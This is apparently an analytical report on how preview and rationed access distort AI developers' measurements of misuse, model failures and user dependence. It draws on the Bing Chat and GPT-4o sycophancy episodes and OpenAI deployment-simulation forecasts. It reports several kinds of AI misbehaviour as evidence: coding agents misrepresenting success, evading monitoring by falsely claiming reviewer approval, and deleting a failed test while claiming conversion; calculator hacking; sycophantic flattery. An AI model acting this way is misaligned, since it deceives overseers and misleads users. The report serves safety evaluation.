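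Suppose that 20 of 100 harmful conversations are political and 80 are spam or abusive roleplay. A detection system built for political misuse catches 80% of the political ones and 10% of the rest, so it finds 16 + 8 = 24 cases, two thirds of them political. If the company then extends the system to catch 80% of every type, it finds 80 cases, only a fifth of them political. The measured rate has more than tripled and the main threat seems to have changed, although users' behavior hasn't. Companies often make this kind of correction during a preview, so part of any rise in measured misuse between preview and general release may come from better detection.

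### What zero cases prove

A developer may find no misuse at all in a small preview. If the true misuse rate is *p* and conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no cases in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with zero cases is the one that makes this chance 5%. That rate is about 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

With no cases in 20,000 conversations, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 3 / 20,000, or 15 per 100,000, so the developer can't rule out the rate of 10 per 100,000 from the ordinary week above. At that rate, it would expect two cases in 20,000 conversations but would see none about one time in seven.

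The bound is too optimistic if the conversations come from a few organisations. Harmful conversations tend to cluster, because a rogue employee or a thief with a stolen key will usually have more than one. Statisticians describe clustering with a correlation, ρ, which is zero if two conversations from the same organisation are no more alike than any other two, and one if an organisation's conversations are all harmful or all harmless. When each organisation contributes *m* conversations, the sample is worth only

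*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

independent conversations. Suppose the 20,000 came from 20 organisations with 1,000 each, and ρ is only 0.01. The divisor is 1 + 999 × 0.01 = 10.99, so the effective sample is about 1,820 and the approximate upper bound is 3 / 1,820, or 165 per 100,000. That is eleven times the bound for independent conversations.

Running the preview for longer hardly helps, but admitting more organisations does:

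| Preview with no cases found, ρ = 0.01 | Conversations | Effective sample | Upper bound per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 organisations, 1,000 conversations each | 20,000 | 1,820 | 165 |
| 20 organisations, 10,000 each | 200,000 | 1,980 | 151 |
| 200 organisations, 1,000 each | 200,000 | 18,198 | 16 |

These bounds are rough because the correction was designed for averages, not for samples with no cases. The developer also has to take a value of ρ from other data, since ρ can't be estimated from a sample with no cases. The choice of ρ greatly affects the bound. With ρ at 0.1, the bound for the first preview would be about 1,500 per 100,000.

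Imperfect detection raises the upper bound further. If the developer finds only half of all harmful conversations, the bound after finding zero cases doubles, to about 330 per 100,000 in the first preview. The bound also applies only to organisations like those in the sample, however large the sample is.

### When most alarms are false

A misuse classifier has to pick out a few harmful conversations from many harmless ones. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In the ordinary week, with 100 harmful conversations in a million, it raises 90 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so 92% of its alarms are false. If misuse were ten times as common, it would raise 900 correct alarms and still about 1,000 false ones, so only 53% would be false.

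A raw count of flags is a poor measure of misuse. If the false-alarm rate rose from 0.10% to 0.11%, perhaps because users started making a new kind of harmless request, the classifier would raise 100 more flags in a million conversations. A doubling of misuse would add only 90. OpenAI also warns that the automatic labels behind its forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol may be imprecise for rare behaviours.

The low misuse rate of a restricted period can also lead a developer to set the wrong threshold. Suppose it can choose between a sensitive setting, with the accuracy above, and a strict one that catches 60% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless ones. Suppose also that 10 conversations in a million are harmful in a vetted preview, compared with 300 in a million in ordinary use.

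| Per million conversations | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preview, sensitive setting | 9 | 1 | 1,000 | 99% |
| Preview, strict setting | 6 | 4 | 100 | 94% |
| Ordinary use, sensitive setting | 270 | 30 | 1,000 | 79% |
| Ordinary use, strict setting | 180 | 120 | 100 | 36% |

During the preview, the sensitive setting catches three more harmful conversations than the strict one but raises 900 more false alarms, or 300 for each extra catch. Many companies would choose the strict setting, particularly if the partners complained about blocked work. In ordinary use, the sensitive setting would catch 90 more harmful conversations with the same 900 extra false alarms, or ten for each extra catch. A company that kept the strict setting would miss 120 harmful conversations in every million instead of 30.

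The developer can make the opposite mistake by setting the threshold during a launch week when many people are testing the safeguards. A sensitive setting seems worthwhile then, but after those people lose interest, it blocks as many harmless users as before while catching far less misuse.

Developers don't always tune a classifier to their current traffic. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless, with a wider margin than at any earlier launch. This protects against an unexpectedly high misuse rate after release, but it frustrates users. Because the classifiers block these requests too, neither the number of blocked requests nor the trigger rate that Anthropic quoted at launch measures misuse.

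### From release to detected misuse

If attackers need time to move to a new model, reports of misuse should show how long the move takes. Anthropic's threat reports don't give this interval, and in most cases they give only the model family. But for a few cases, the model's release date allows a rough estimate.

| Case | Claude model | Time since the model's release |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation by the Chinese developer MiniMax | A new model, not named | Misuse within 24 hours |
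| Grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox | Opus 5 | Use and discovery within six weeks |
| Distillation of cybersecurity skills by Zhipu | Opus 4.6 | Misuse still going on at least four months later |
| Research on bird flu | Sonnet 4, then Haiku 4.5 | Discovery about a year after Sonnet 4's release |

MiniMax could move so fast because it already had everything in place. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it was in the middle of a campaign of more than 13 million exchanges when Anthropic released a new model, and it redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within a day. The orthopoxvirus application came through a reseller that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, so that user didn't have to build anything either. (Anthropic counts it among its biological misuse cases, but the research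 was dual-use and the classifiers did not block it.)

These few cases suggest that the first weeks of data include attackers who already have accounts and software, but miss those who need a new method or prefer an older model. The cases can't establish how common each kind of attacker is, because Anthropic describes them as the most notable and novel it found rather than as typical misuse, and nobody knows how long undiscovered operations took to start using a new model.

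This also limits what Fable 5's good record shows. Apart from one distillation case, Anthropic's report contains no cases of misuse of Fable or Mythos-class models through August 2026. Because of the suspension in June, Fable 5 had been available for only about nine weeks by then. Its safeguards probably explain part of this record, as Zhipu's retreat suggests. But the report is a selection of notable cases with no denominator, so even the rule of three can't be used to estimate an upper limit on the misuse rate.

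A free trial at one company may raise the misuse count at another. Xiaomi offered its model MiMo-V2-Pro free for a limited period, then extended the offer. Anthropic found that Xiaomi had replayed its own users' conversations through Claude to make training data, sending more than 400,000 requests over 20 days in March and April 2026. Most of this activity began just as the trial was ending. Anthropic says Xiaomi may have launched the trial to collect conversations for this purpose. If so, Claude's own release schedule would not explain the resulting rise in misuse.

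### Side-effect reports after a drug's launch

Drug safety researchers have studied a similar problem for forty years. Companies test a drug on fairly uniform groups of patients before approval, and after approval regulators rely partly on doctors and patients to report side effects. In 1984 J. C. P. Weber examined side effect reports on seven anti-inflammatory drugs in Britain and found that the reports peaked around the end of a drug's second year on the market and then declined. Other researchers came to treat this "Weber effect" as a general rule. But under British guidelines at the time, doctors were supposed to watch new drugs especially closely for two years, so the peak may have reflected their attention rather than the drugs.

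In *The Weber Effect and the United States Food and Drug Administration* (2014), Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues looked for the pattern in 334,984 American reports on 62 drugs approved between 2006 and 2010. For most drugs, reports increased for about nine months and then stayed fairly level. Of the 42 drugs with enough data to test for a decline after the second year, only six showed one. *Diverging Safety Signals*, a later European study of three drugs for spinal muscular atrophy, found the pattern in one of them. Because not every product has a launch peak, a developer that assumed one and discounted its early misuse figures without checking could be making a mistake.

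Hoffman and colleagues had no data on how many people took each drug, so they could study only the number of reports. Arora, Jalali and Vohora (2017), in *Relevance of the Weber effect in contemporary pharmacovigilance of oncology drugs*, estimated sales for seven of their 15 cancer drugs. All seven had more reports in their second year than in their first, but for five of them, reports per thousand units sold fell, as in the hypothetical access-window example. The sales figures are approximate because they were calculated by dividing each drug's revenue by a published price.

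Even with a good denominator, a rate can fall for more than one reason. Doctors in Japan monitored every patient who took the arthritis drug iguratimod, and side effects were most frequent just after its launch. *Effectiveness of drug safety measures* credits the later decline largely to warnings and precautions that the manufacturer introduced, but notes that an intensive search for side effects can also produce an early peak. Similarly, if misuse falls after an AI company tightens its safeguards during a preview, the company can't easily tell whether the safeguards caused the drop, because users' curiosity may have worn off in the same weeks.

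The comparison is imperfect. Misusers, unlike side effects, can hide or switch to another model when a developer starts looking for them. AI developers also have logs, while drug regulators depend on people to send in reports. Later accounts often leave out Weber's observation that the decline was in mild reactions, while reports of serious ones, such as perforated ulcers, stayed fairly constant. Misuse could follow the same pattern. If violations by curious people fell from 90 in the launch month to 30 in a later month, while serious attacks rose from 10 to 20, total misuse would halve even though serious misuse doubled.

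## Which model failures early traffic reveals and which it misses

A model can fail people even when they aren't trying to misuse it. It may lose track of a long conversation, report an abandoned task as finished, or praise a plan that deserves criticism. These failures depend on how people use the model, so a developer's early logs contain only the ones that early users' habits trigger.

### What a fault needs in order to appear

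Some faults appear only deep into a conversation. Take a hypothetical chatbot that works well for the first 14 questions of a session, then has a 1% chance of giving an erratic reply to each later question. A session of 30 questions gives it 16 chances to go wrong, so the probability of at least one erratic reply is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. If all other sessions are short, the developer's view of the fault depends on how many sessions reach 30 questions:

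| Users | Sessions that reach 30 questions | Sessions with the fault, per 100,000 | Sessions needed, on average, to see one case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts, no cap | 2% | 297 | About 340 |
| Ordinary users, no cap | 0.2% | 30 | About 3,400 |
| Anyone, cap of five questions | None | 0 | No case ever appears |

Enthusiasts trigger the fault ten times as often as ordinary users, so they expose it ten times sooner, but their failure rate is ten times too high as a forecast of ordinary use. The cap prevents everyone from triggering the fault, so the fault doesn't appear in the usage data.

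Early traffic can also miss failures that appear only on harder tasks. A model that passes every short programming exercise may still damage a large program, and the developer won't see that failure if a tight usage cap has kept long jobs out of the logs.

Other faults appear only when the model can use tools. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions, and evaded monitoring in about 2%, for instance by falsely claiming that a reviewing agent had approved their work. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then said it had converted the tests. If misrepresentation occurred in 2% of a preview's coding sessions, the chance of seeing no case in 200 independent sessions would be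 under 2%. A small preview among programmers should therefore include this fault, while millions of chats in which the model has no code to edit would not. Someone would still have to check the agent's work to notice it.

A short access window is least likely to reveal faults that build up over weeks. If people join at a steady pace during a 14-day window, the average user has had the model for only seven days when the window closes. Small errors that accumulate in a program, or a tendency to agree with a user's bad idea, may do little visible damage in that time.

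### Bing Chat's long conversations

Microsoft learned how session length affected its Bing chatbot in February 2023, when it opened a preview of the search engine with the chatbot built in. People had to join a waitlist, which was still required on 22 February (Associated Press, 2023). After a week, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a series of posts to testers, reported that the preview had testers in more than 169 countries and that 71% of them had given the AI's answers a thumbs up. But it also reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that Microsoft hadn't intended.

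That description understated what some testers saw. *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* (2023), an NPR report published by WHYY, describes how the chatbot insulted the Associated Press reporter Matt O'Brien and compared him to Hitler. It told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that it loved him and that he didn't love his spouse. To explain such replies, Microsoft said that a long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone.

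Intense early users of Microsoft's preview found a fault that the company's own staff had missed. Within days, they were holding conversations that lasted hours and veered into personal territory. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told NPR that the company hadn't expected this. Many of the users were journalists and enthusiasts, who had more reason to keep a strange conversation going than someone looking for a restaurant.

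The preview revealed much less about how common the fault was. Mehdi spoke of "a handful of examples" among a million testers. Microsoft had told testers that about 1% of chats contained 50 or more messages, or about 25 questions if questions and replies both count as messages. Even at one chat per tester, 1% would be 10,000 chats well past the length at which trouble could start. Either the fault was rare even in long chats or most people who met it didn't report it, and the public figures don't show which.

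On 17 February Microsoft limited chats to five turns a session and 50 a day, where a turn is one question and its reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and the system cleared the earlier conversation so that it couldn't confuse the model. Microsoft said the vast majority of people found their answers within five turns.

The five-turn cap probably removed most of the erratic replies, but it also removed the sessions of 15 or more questions that Microsoft needed to study them. If engineers had adjusted the model the following week, the preview's traffic couldn't have shown whether the adjustment worked. Erratic replies per session would have fallen steeply either way, because even an unrepaired model would have behaved well for five turns.

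Microsoft acknowledged that internal testing wouldn't typically produce such long and intricate sessions, and said it was running an open preview "precisely to find these atypical use cases". It raised the limit to six turns within days and planned to restore longer chats. Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023) reports that the limit reached 30 turns on 1 June, more than three months after the cap began. These cautious increases let Microsoft observe slightly longer sessions each time, but in June it still couldn't have seen a fault that took 40 turns to appear.

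The limit could also change how people used their turns. Microsoft added a counter and coloured signals under each reply so that users could see when they would have to start again. Users near the limit may save an important question for a new session, or split a long enquiry into several short ones. Splitting enquiries raises the number of sessions, so failures per session would fall even if the number of failures stayed the same.

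Microsoft had an earlier chance to notice the problem. Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*, found complaints on a Microsoft support forum from people in India, where the company had been testing a chatbot based on earlier models since late 2020. One user said the chatbot had called her "irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) dates her post to 23 November 2022, more than two months before the wider preview. The employee who answered questions on the forum didn't seem to know what the users were talking about. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, at first said that nobody had complained during a year of testing, then acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases.

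The Indian tests suggest that exposing the fault may not have required a rush of intense users. These smaller, quieter tests had produced similar replies, and at least one person had described them in writing. The models may have differed, so this wasn't necessarily the same fault. Still, Microsoft seems to have lost this information because nobody was relaying posts from a support forum to the people building the product, a problem that a larger or more typical group of testers wouldn't have fixed.

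### GPT-4o and the users who liked it

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. A small trial seems to have missed the fault, which became apparent after wide release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release a sycophantic model update. OpenAI's standard tests mostly gave good results. The company then ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing it with the old version on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences, and patterns of use. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and the company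 went ahead because of the users' response.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The small trial probably failed because of what it measured rather than its size. It measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. Suppose 70% of users prefer a flattering answer to a frank one. A test with 1,000 people would estimate that share to within about 3 percentage points, and a test with a million people would estimate it to within about 0.1. Both tests would favour the flattering model, and the larger one would only make the estimate more precise. The update's training had the same weakness, because it included a new reward based on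 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this helped weaken the main signal that had held sycophancy in check.

This counts against a simple version of the rationing hypothesis. An A/B test normally assigns ordinary users at random, so the participants needn't be enthusiasts, vetted experts or people hurrying before a deadline. OpenAI could have missed the fault even with a typical group of early users, because it didn't measure the right thing.

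The wide release did add enough users for complaints to become obvious. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, by OpenAI's count. If one user in 10,000 had complained, a test with 100,000 people would have produced ten complaints, which a company could easily overlook, while the wide release would have produced 50,000. The test size and complaint figures are illustrative, because OpenAI hasn't published its own.

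Time may have mattered too. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. It later added that the model's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so broadly. OpenAI recognised the flattery two days after completing the release, so people didn't need weeks of contact to notice it. But a brief test can't show what months of agreement do to someone, and any harm to people who relied on the model for personal advice could have taken much longer to appear.

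Praise from users had hidden a problem even before the update. According to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, Sam Altman had begun receiving emails by March 2025 about conversations in which people felt ChatGPT understood them as nothing had before. In some of these conversations, the chatbot was validating delusions. Most feedback systems would record such emails as positive reviews.

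Among other changes, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch. In some cases, it also planned an "alpha" phase for volunteers to give direct feedback. Volunteers can explain what bothers them, which a thumbs-up button can't capture. But they would be a self-selected group, much like the people on a waitlist, so OpenAI would have to be careful about using their reports to estimate how common a problem is.

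### Forecasting failures from old conversations

The Bing Chat and GPT-4o cases are single episodes, and neither Microsoft nor OpenAI published a failure rate for them. The best numbers come from OpenAI's deployment simulations, in which an unreleased model continues prefixes of old conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* lets us examine how much less accurate a forecast is when it uses conversations from a different time or a different group of people.

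The researchers draw the prefixes at random from recent ChatGPT traffic. An automated audit searches the new model's replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to track, and the researchers add the important ones to their list. They then finalise the instructions for a grading model, which labels each reply. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast for that label. After release, the grader applies the same instructions to the new model's replies to users, so the researchers can compare the forecast with the actual share.

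They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 categories, 11 of which concern content the model shouldn't produce, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the rest concern dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts before the release, then improved the simulator and registered new ones before looking at the real rates. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

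The simulations' 92% and the challenging prompts' 54% represent 12 and 7 correct directions out of 13 cases. These cases, from three changes of model, are the ones in which both methods applied and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concern extremist content. Those prompts produced no extremist replies from any of the models, so they gave no direction, and the researchers scored the ties as wrong. Without the extremism cases, the simulations were right in nine out of ten cases and the challenging prompts in seven. That still favours real traffic, but ten cases are too few to show by how much.

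OpenAI also compared its simulation-based forecasts with a crude baseline, which assumed that every failure rate would stay the same as under the previous model. The forecasts did better than the baseline in 11 of GPT-5.4's 20 categories, and had no overall advantage on the registered measure. They were more useful when failure rates changed, doing better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates moved by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with three of the nine whose rates were steadier.

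OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the median error across its forecasts at a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 6.7. Some were much worse, as these rates for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies, show:

| Failure | Previous model's rate | Forecast | Real rate | Forecast's error | Error if assuming no change |
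|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6-fold | 2.2-fold |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21-fold | 3.2-fold |

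Calculator hacking is when a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for information. It first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers later simulated that model's release and found that their audit would have caught the fault. For GPT-5.4, the simulator predicted that the fault would become rarer, but it became three times as common.

The size of the sample limits what an audit can find. OpenAI assumed that its audit would catch any new kind of misbehaviour that occurred at least ten times in the sample. Allowing for chance and for up to ten new kinds, the researchers calculated that a sample of 700,000 replies should reveal any that occurs in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies, a rate that would produce 20 cases in the sample on average. By the same reasoning, a preview that supplied 20,000 replies would reliably reveal only faults that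 occur in more than 100 of every 100,000. Five of the 20 categories tracked for GPT-5.4 were that common. A small preview can still reveal a rarer fault by luck, or because its users use the model intensively enough to provoke it.

### Different conversations or a different environment

A forecast can go wrong because the old conversations differ from the new ones, or because the simulator differs from the real product. OpenAI separated the two by having GPT-5.4 continue prefixes from its own deployment as well as from GPT-5.2's. Call the failure rate on GPT-5.2's prefixes the forecast, and the rate on GPT-5.4's own prefixes the replay. Then

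forecast / real rate = (forecast / replay) × (replay / real rate)

The first ratio compares cases that differ only in their conversations. The second compares the simulator with real use, where the model and the source of the conversations are the same and only the environment differs. The two errors can cancel. If old conversations halved the forecast and a faulty simulator doubled it, the forecast would be right by accident.

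For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including most of the error on calculator hacking. With a perfect simulator, the largest remaining error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to run the model and the software that serves ChatGPT, which they say they have since corrected. These results count against the hypothesis that rationing skews the data badly. If changes in users and their requests were the main danger, the old conversations should have caused larger errors.

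However, users in a real preview have the actual product, or something close to it, rather than a simulation. This removes most of the environment error, but their conversations may still differ from later ones. For a developer reading preview logs, the relevant figure is therefore the 2.5-fold error. It is smaller than the simulator's error but still large enough to notice, since a company could prepare for 100 failures a day and get 250.

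OpenAI also measured a fairly small change in conversations. It sampled the GPT-5.2 prefixes between 11 December and 31 January, and the GPT-5.4 conversations between 12 and 26 March. Both sets came from ChatGPT users with general access to the model. The prefixes were a few weeks older, covered a holiday season and included the older model's replies. Going from a few vetted companies to the public, or from the last night of a free trial to a paid plan, could be a much bigger change. The study doesn't show whether the error would be bigger in those cases, because OpenAI didn't test rationing itself in any of the four launches.

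A product can also change between a preview and general release. If preview users get a model without ChatGPT's browser, they can't trigger calculator hacking, however many users there are. The difference in environment would then cause a large error even with real logs, and the developer would do better to look for missing tools than for missing kinds of user.

Any cap in force when people wrote the prefixes also limits their length. If Microsoft had used this method in the week after it capped Bing Chat, no prefix could have contained more than five questions. Microsoft would have predicted a well-behaved model, even if it was about to allow 30 questions. OpenAI also simulates only the next reply, so it doesn't capture how a person and a new model adapt to each other. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve its estimates. This is somewhat reassuring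 about the categories OpenAI tracks, but not about faults that appear only after weeks of use.

People grow attached to a chatbot over time, so such a fault may explain part of the threefold error on emotional reliance. But some of the error must have come from the simulator, because different conversations could account for at most about a 2.5-fold error in any category.

### How much the source of the conversations matters

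The WildChat tests used a much less similar set of conversations. Researchers built WildChat, a public collection, in 2023 and 2024 by offering free use of ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to people who agreed to release their anonymised chats. OpenAI took 100,000 of these conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply.

Forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT traffic. If a failure really occurs 20 times in 100,000 replies, errors of that size would put the forecast at about 49 or 8 with WildChat, and about 35 or 11 with recent traffic. Forecasts based on WildChat were also right about which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

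These results support the hypothesis, because forecasts got worse when they were based on older conversations from a different group of users. WildChat resembles a promotion, since its users got a strong model free on special terms. But its conversations also differ from recent traffic in age, topics and the models that wrote the earlier replies, so we can't isolate the effect of free access. The loss of accuracy was also modest for such different data, as conversations more than a year old, with much weaker models, still predicted most categories to within a factor of three. Quite unrepresentative traffic may therefore be good enough for a developer that wants only a rough idea of which failures are common, but not for one that wants to know whether a failure has become twice as common.

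Changes in failure rates during a single model's deployment further support the hypothesis. The researchers compared how much each failure rate varied from week to week under one model with how much it changed from that model to the next. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change between successive deployments. For a typical category, the measured failure rate depended more on which weeks the developer sampled than on which of two successive models it was running. In the categories with the biggest swings, the change of model mattered more.

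If a rate moves that much under broad access, two weeks of preview traffic are a weak basis for predicting the following six months. But some or all of the movement may have come from OpenAI's own changes, since it updated the model's standing instructions and made other adjustments during these deployments. The weekly rates can't separate the effects of those changes from the effects of changes in what people asked.

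### The traffic left out of the forecasts

The ChatGPT forecasts exclude API, Codex and ChatGPT Enterprise traffic, as well as temporary chats, conversations with attached files and anything from people who don't let OpenAI use their data for improvement. The 2.5-fold figure therefore describes consumer chats. Developers often give early access to the customers these forecasts leave out, as OpenAI did when it ran the GPT-5.6 preview only through the API and Codex. Early business traffic could be a better guide if those users have steadier habits, or a worse one if a few large customers dominate the logs.

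OpenAI studied coding agents separately, using about 120,000 tasks that its employees had given to GPT-5.4 in Codex. A coding agent reads files, runs programs and contacts other services, so letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. The researchers instead had another model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a judging model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to outside services, the judge chose the simulated session 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Failure rates in the simulated sessions were also close to those in real ones.

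This suggests that developers can fix much of the environment error, even for agents. The experiment didn't test whether employees' tasks can stand in for customers' tasks. OpenAI still relies on staff traffic to forecast misaligned behaviour, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes a forecast based on internal Codex use.

The researchers also left out the weeks that would be most informative about a restricted release. In the week-by-week comparison, they dropped every week with less than half the median amount of data, which may have included weeks when a model was still reaching its users. They excluded GPT-5.4 from that comparison because its data covered too short a period. For the main forecasts, they measured GPT-5.4's real failure rates from seven to 21 days after its release. That suits a study of settled use, but it omits the first week, when curious people are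 most likely to try the model for the first time.

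## Whether heavy early use shows dependence

Someone who spends six hours a day with a model during its last free week may depend on it, or they may be finishing a big project, enjoying something new, or getting through work that would otherwise be expensive. The usage counts would look the same in every case.

Dependence here means use that continues despite harm, or real impairment when access stops. The hypothetical people in the table below each have 50 conversations in the last week of an access window, but for different reasons. The middle columns show how many conversations they would have each week if access then became permanent.

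| Reason for heavy use | First week of permanent access | Two months later | If access ends instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| High value | 50 | 50 | Does the work another way, at more cost |
| Novelty | 35 | 10 | Moves on |
| Rush before the deadline | 5 | 20 | Has already finished the urgent work |
| Dependence | 50 | 50 or more | Is distressed, or struggles with things they could once do alone |

After two months, a developer can tell whether heavy early use came from novelty or from people rushing to use the model while they had access. But however long the developer waits, steady use could reflect either high value or dependence. To tell which, the developer has to know whether the use does harm or how people cope without the model, and usage counts don't record either.

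Impairment also has to be judged against what people could do before they had the model. Suppose someone wrote four reports a week before they had it and eight with it. If they go back to four when access ends, they have only lost the model's benefit. A fall to two would suggest impairment. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) describes an experiment in which 61 students worked with or without ChatGPT for seven days and answered a follow-up survey a month later. The gain in creativity disappeared once students no longer had ChatGPT, which by itself shows only that the tool had been useful.

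### How researchers measure dependence

Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab used questionnaires to measure emotional dependence and problematic use in a four-week randomised trial of chatbot use. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines emotional dependence, scored from 1 to 5, as distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. Problematic use is excessive, compulsive use that damages physical, mental or social well-being.

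The 981 people who finished the trial had agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voice modes, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended with higher scores for emotional dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier scores. But the researchers didn't randomly assign how long people used ChatGPT, so people prone to dependence may have used it more.

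The trial also provides little evidence about the kind of heavy use that an access window can produce. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. The trial first measured dependence at the end of week one, when the average score was 1.45, so it couldn't measure any dependence that formed in the first few days. It had no group that went without a chatbot, and about 61% of the 2,539 people recruited didn't complete it.

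Alongside the trial, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million real conversations to look for emotional signs such as seeking support or expressing affection. They focused on people's use of Advanced Voice Mode, a feature for talking to ChatGPT aloud, soon after its release. They followed about 6,000 "power users", each among the mode's top 1,000 users on at least one day, as well as other users.

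Most of these people rarely showed most of the signs. The signs appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and for a few people in more than half of their conversations. So even the heaviest users of a new feature were usually not emotionally attached. Over three months the signs mostly held steady or declined, though they increased for a small number of people. Some of the decline may be an artefact, because people entered the study group on a day of unusually heavy use, when they may also have talked more personally.

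Longer conversations can also make people look more dependent than they are. One version of the classifiers checks each message and flags the whole conversation if any message shows a sign. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that this can produce false positives in long conversations. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.5% of messages, it would flag about 5% of ten-message conversations and 18% of forty-message ones, even if nobody was attached to the model. People finishing long projects before a deadline could raise the count this way.

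OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) provides the most widely applicable figure. It estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed signs of possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Its definition of concerning use includes exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. At that rate, 150,000 of every 100 million weekly users would show such signs, but a preview with 1,000 typical users would have a 22% chance of including none of them.

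OpenAI warns that small changes in method can greatly alter estimates of something this rare, that its system has to tolerate some false positives, and that later figures may not be comparable. It also says in a separate post that GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o, so a lower rate after a launch could reflect the new model's replies as well as changes in its users.

The estimate leaves out people who have no feelings for ChatGPT but can't do their jobs without it. A newer questionnaire called LLM-D12 scores this practical dependence separately from the emotional kind. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used its practical questions, which give scores from 6 to 36, to recruit frequent users of language models in South Korea. A content creator who used them more than 21 times a day had the lowest score of the ten people studied,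 16. An English teacher who used them six to ten times a day scored 26. Ten people are too few to establish a pattern, but these two show that a count of uses can rank people by dependence in the wrong order.

An earlier study of people who use chatbots for company suggests the same thing. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024) found no significant direct link between session length and loneliness, and one of the two groups with the most problematic use consisted of moderate users.

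People asked whether they are dependent on a chatbot may count its usefulness as dependence. Young adults interviewed for *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) named efficiency, constant use and handing over tasks as contributors to dependence. Someone who uses a chatbot to get through dull work quickly could describe themselves as dependent without any harm or impairment.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) grades dependence from the text of real conversations. Its most severe grade describes someone who can't function without the AI and is extremely distressed when it is unavailable, which is close to the definition used here. However, one of the listed signs is "desperate pleas for continued access", and people with no other sign of dependence may plead for a model when its developer has just announced that it is going away. To grade conversations from just before a model is withdrawn,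 a grader would also need evidence from the rest of the person's life.

### Two weeks without AI

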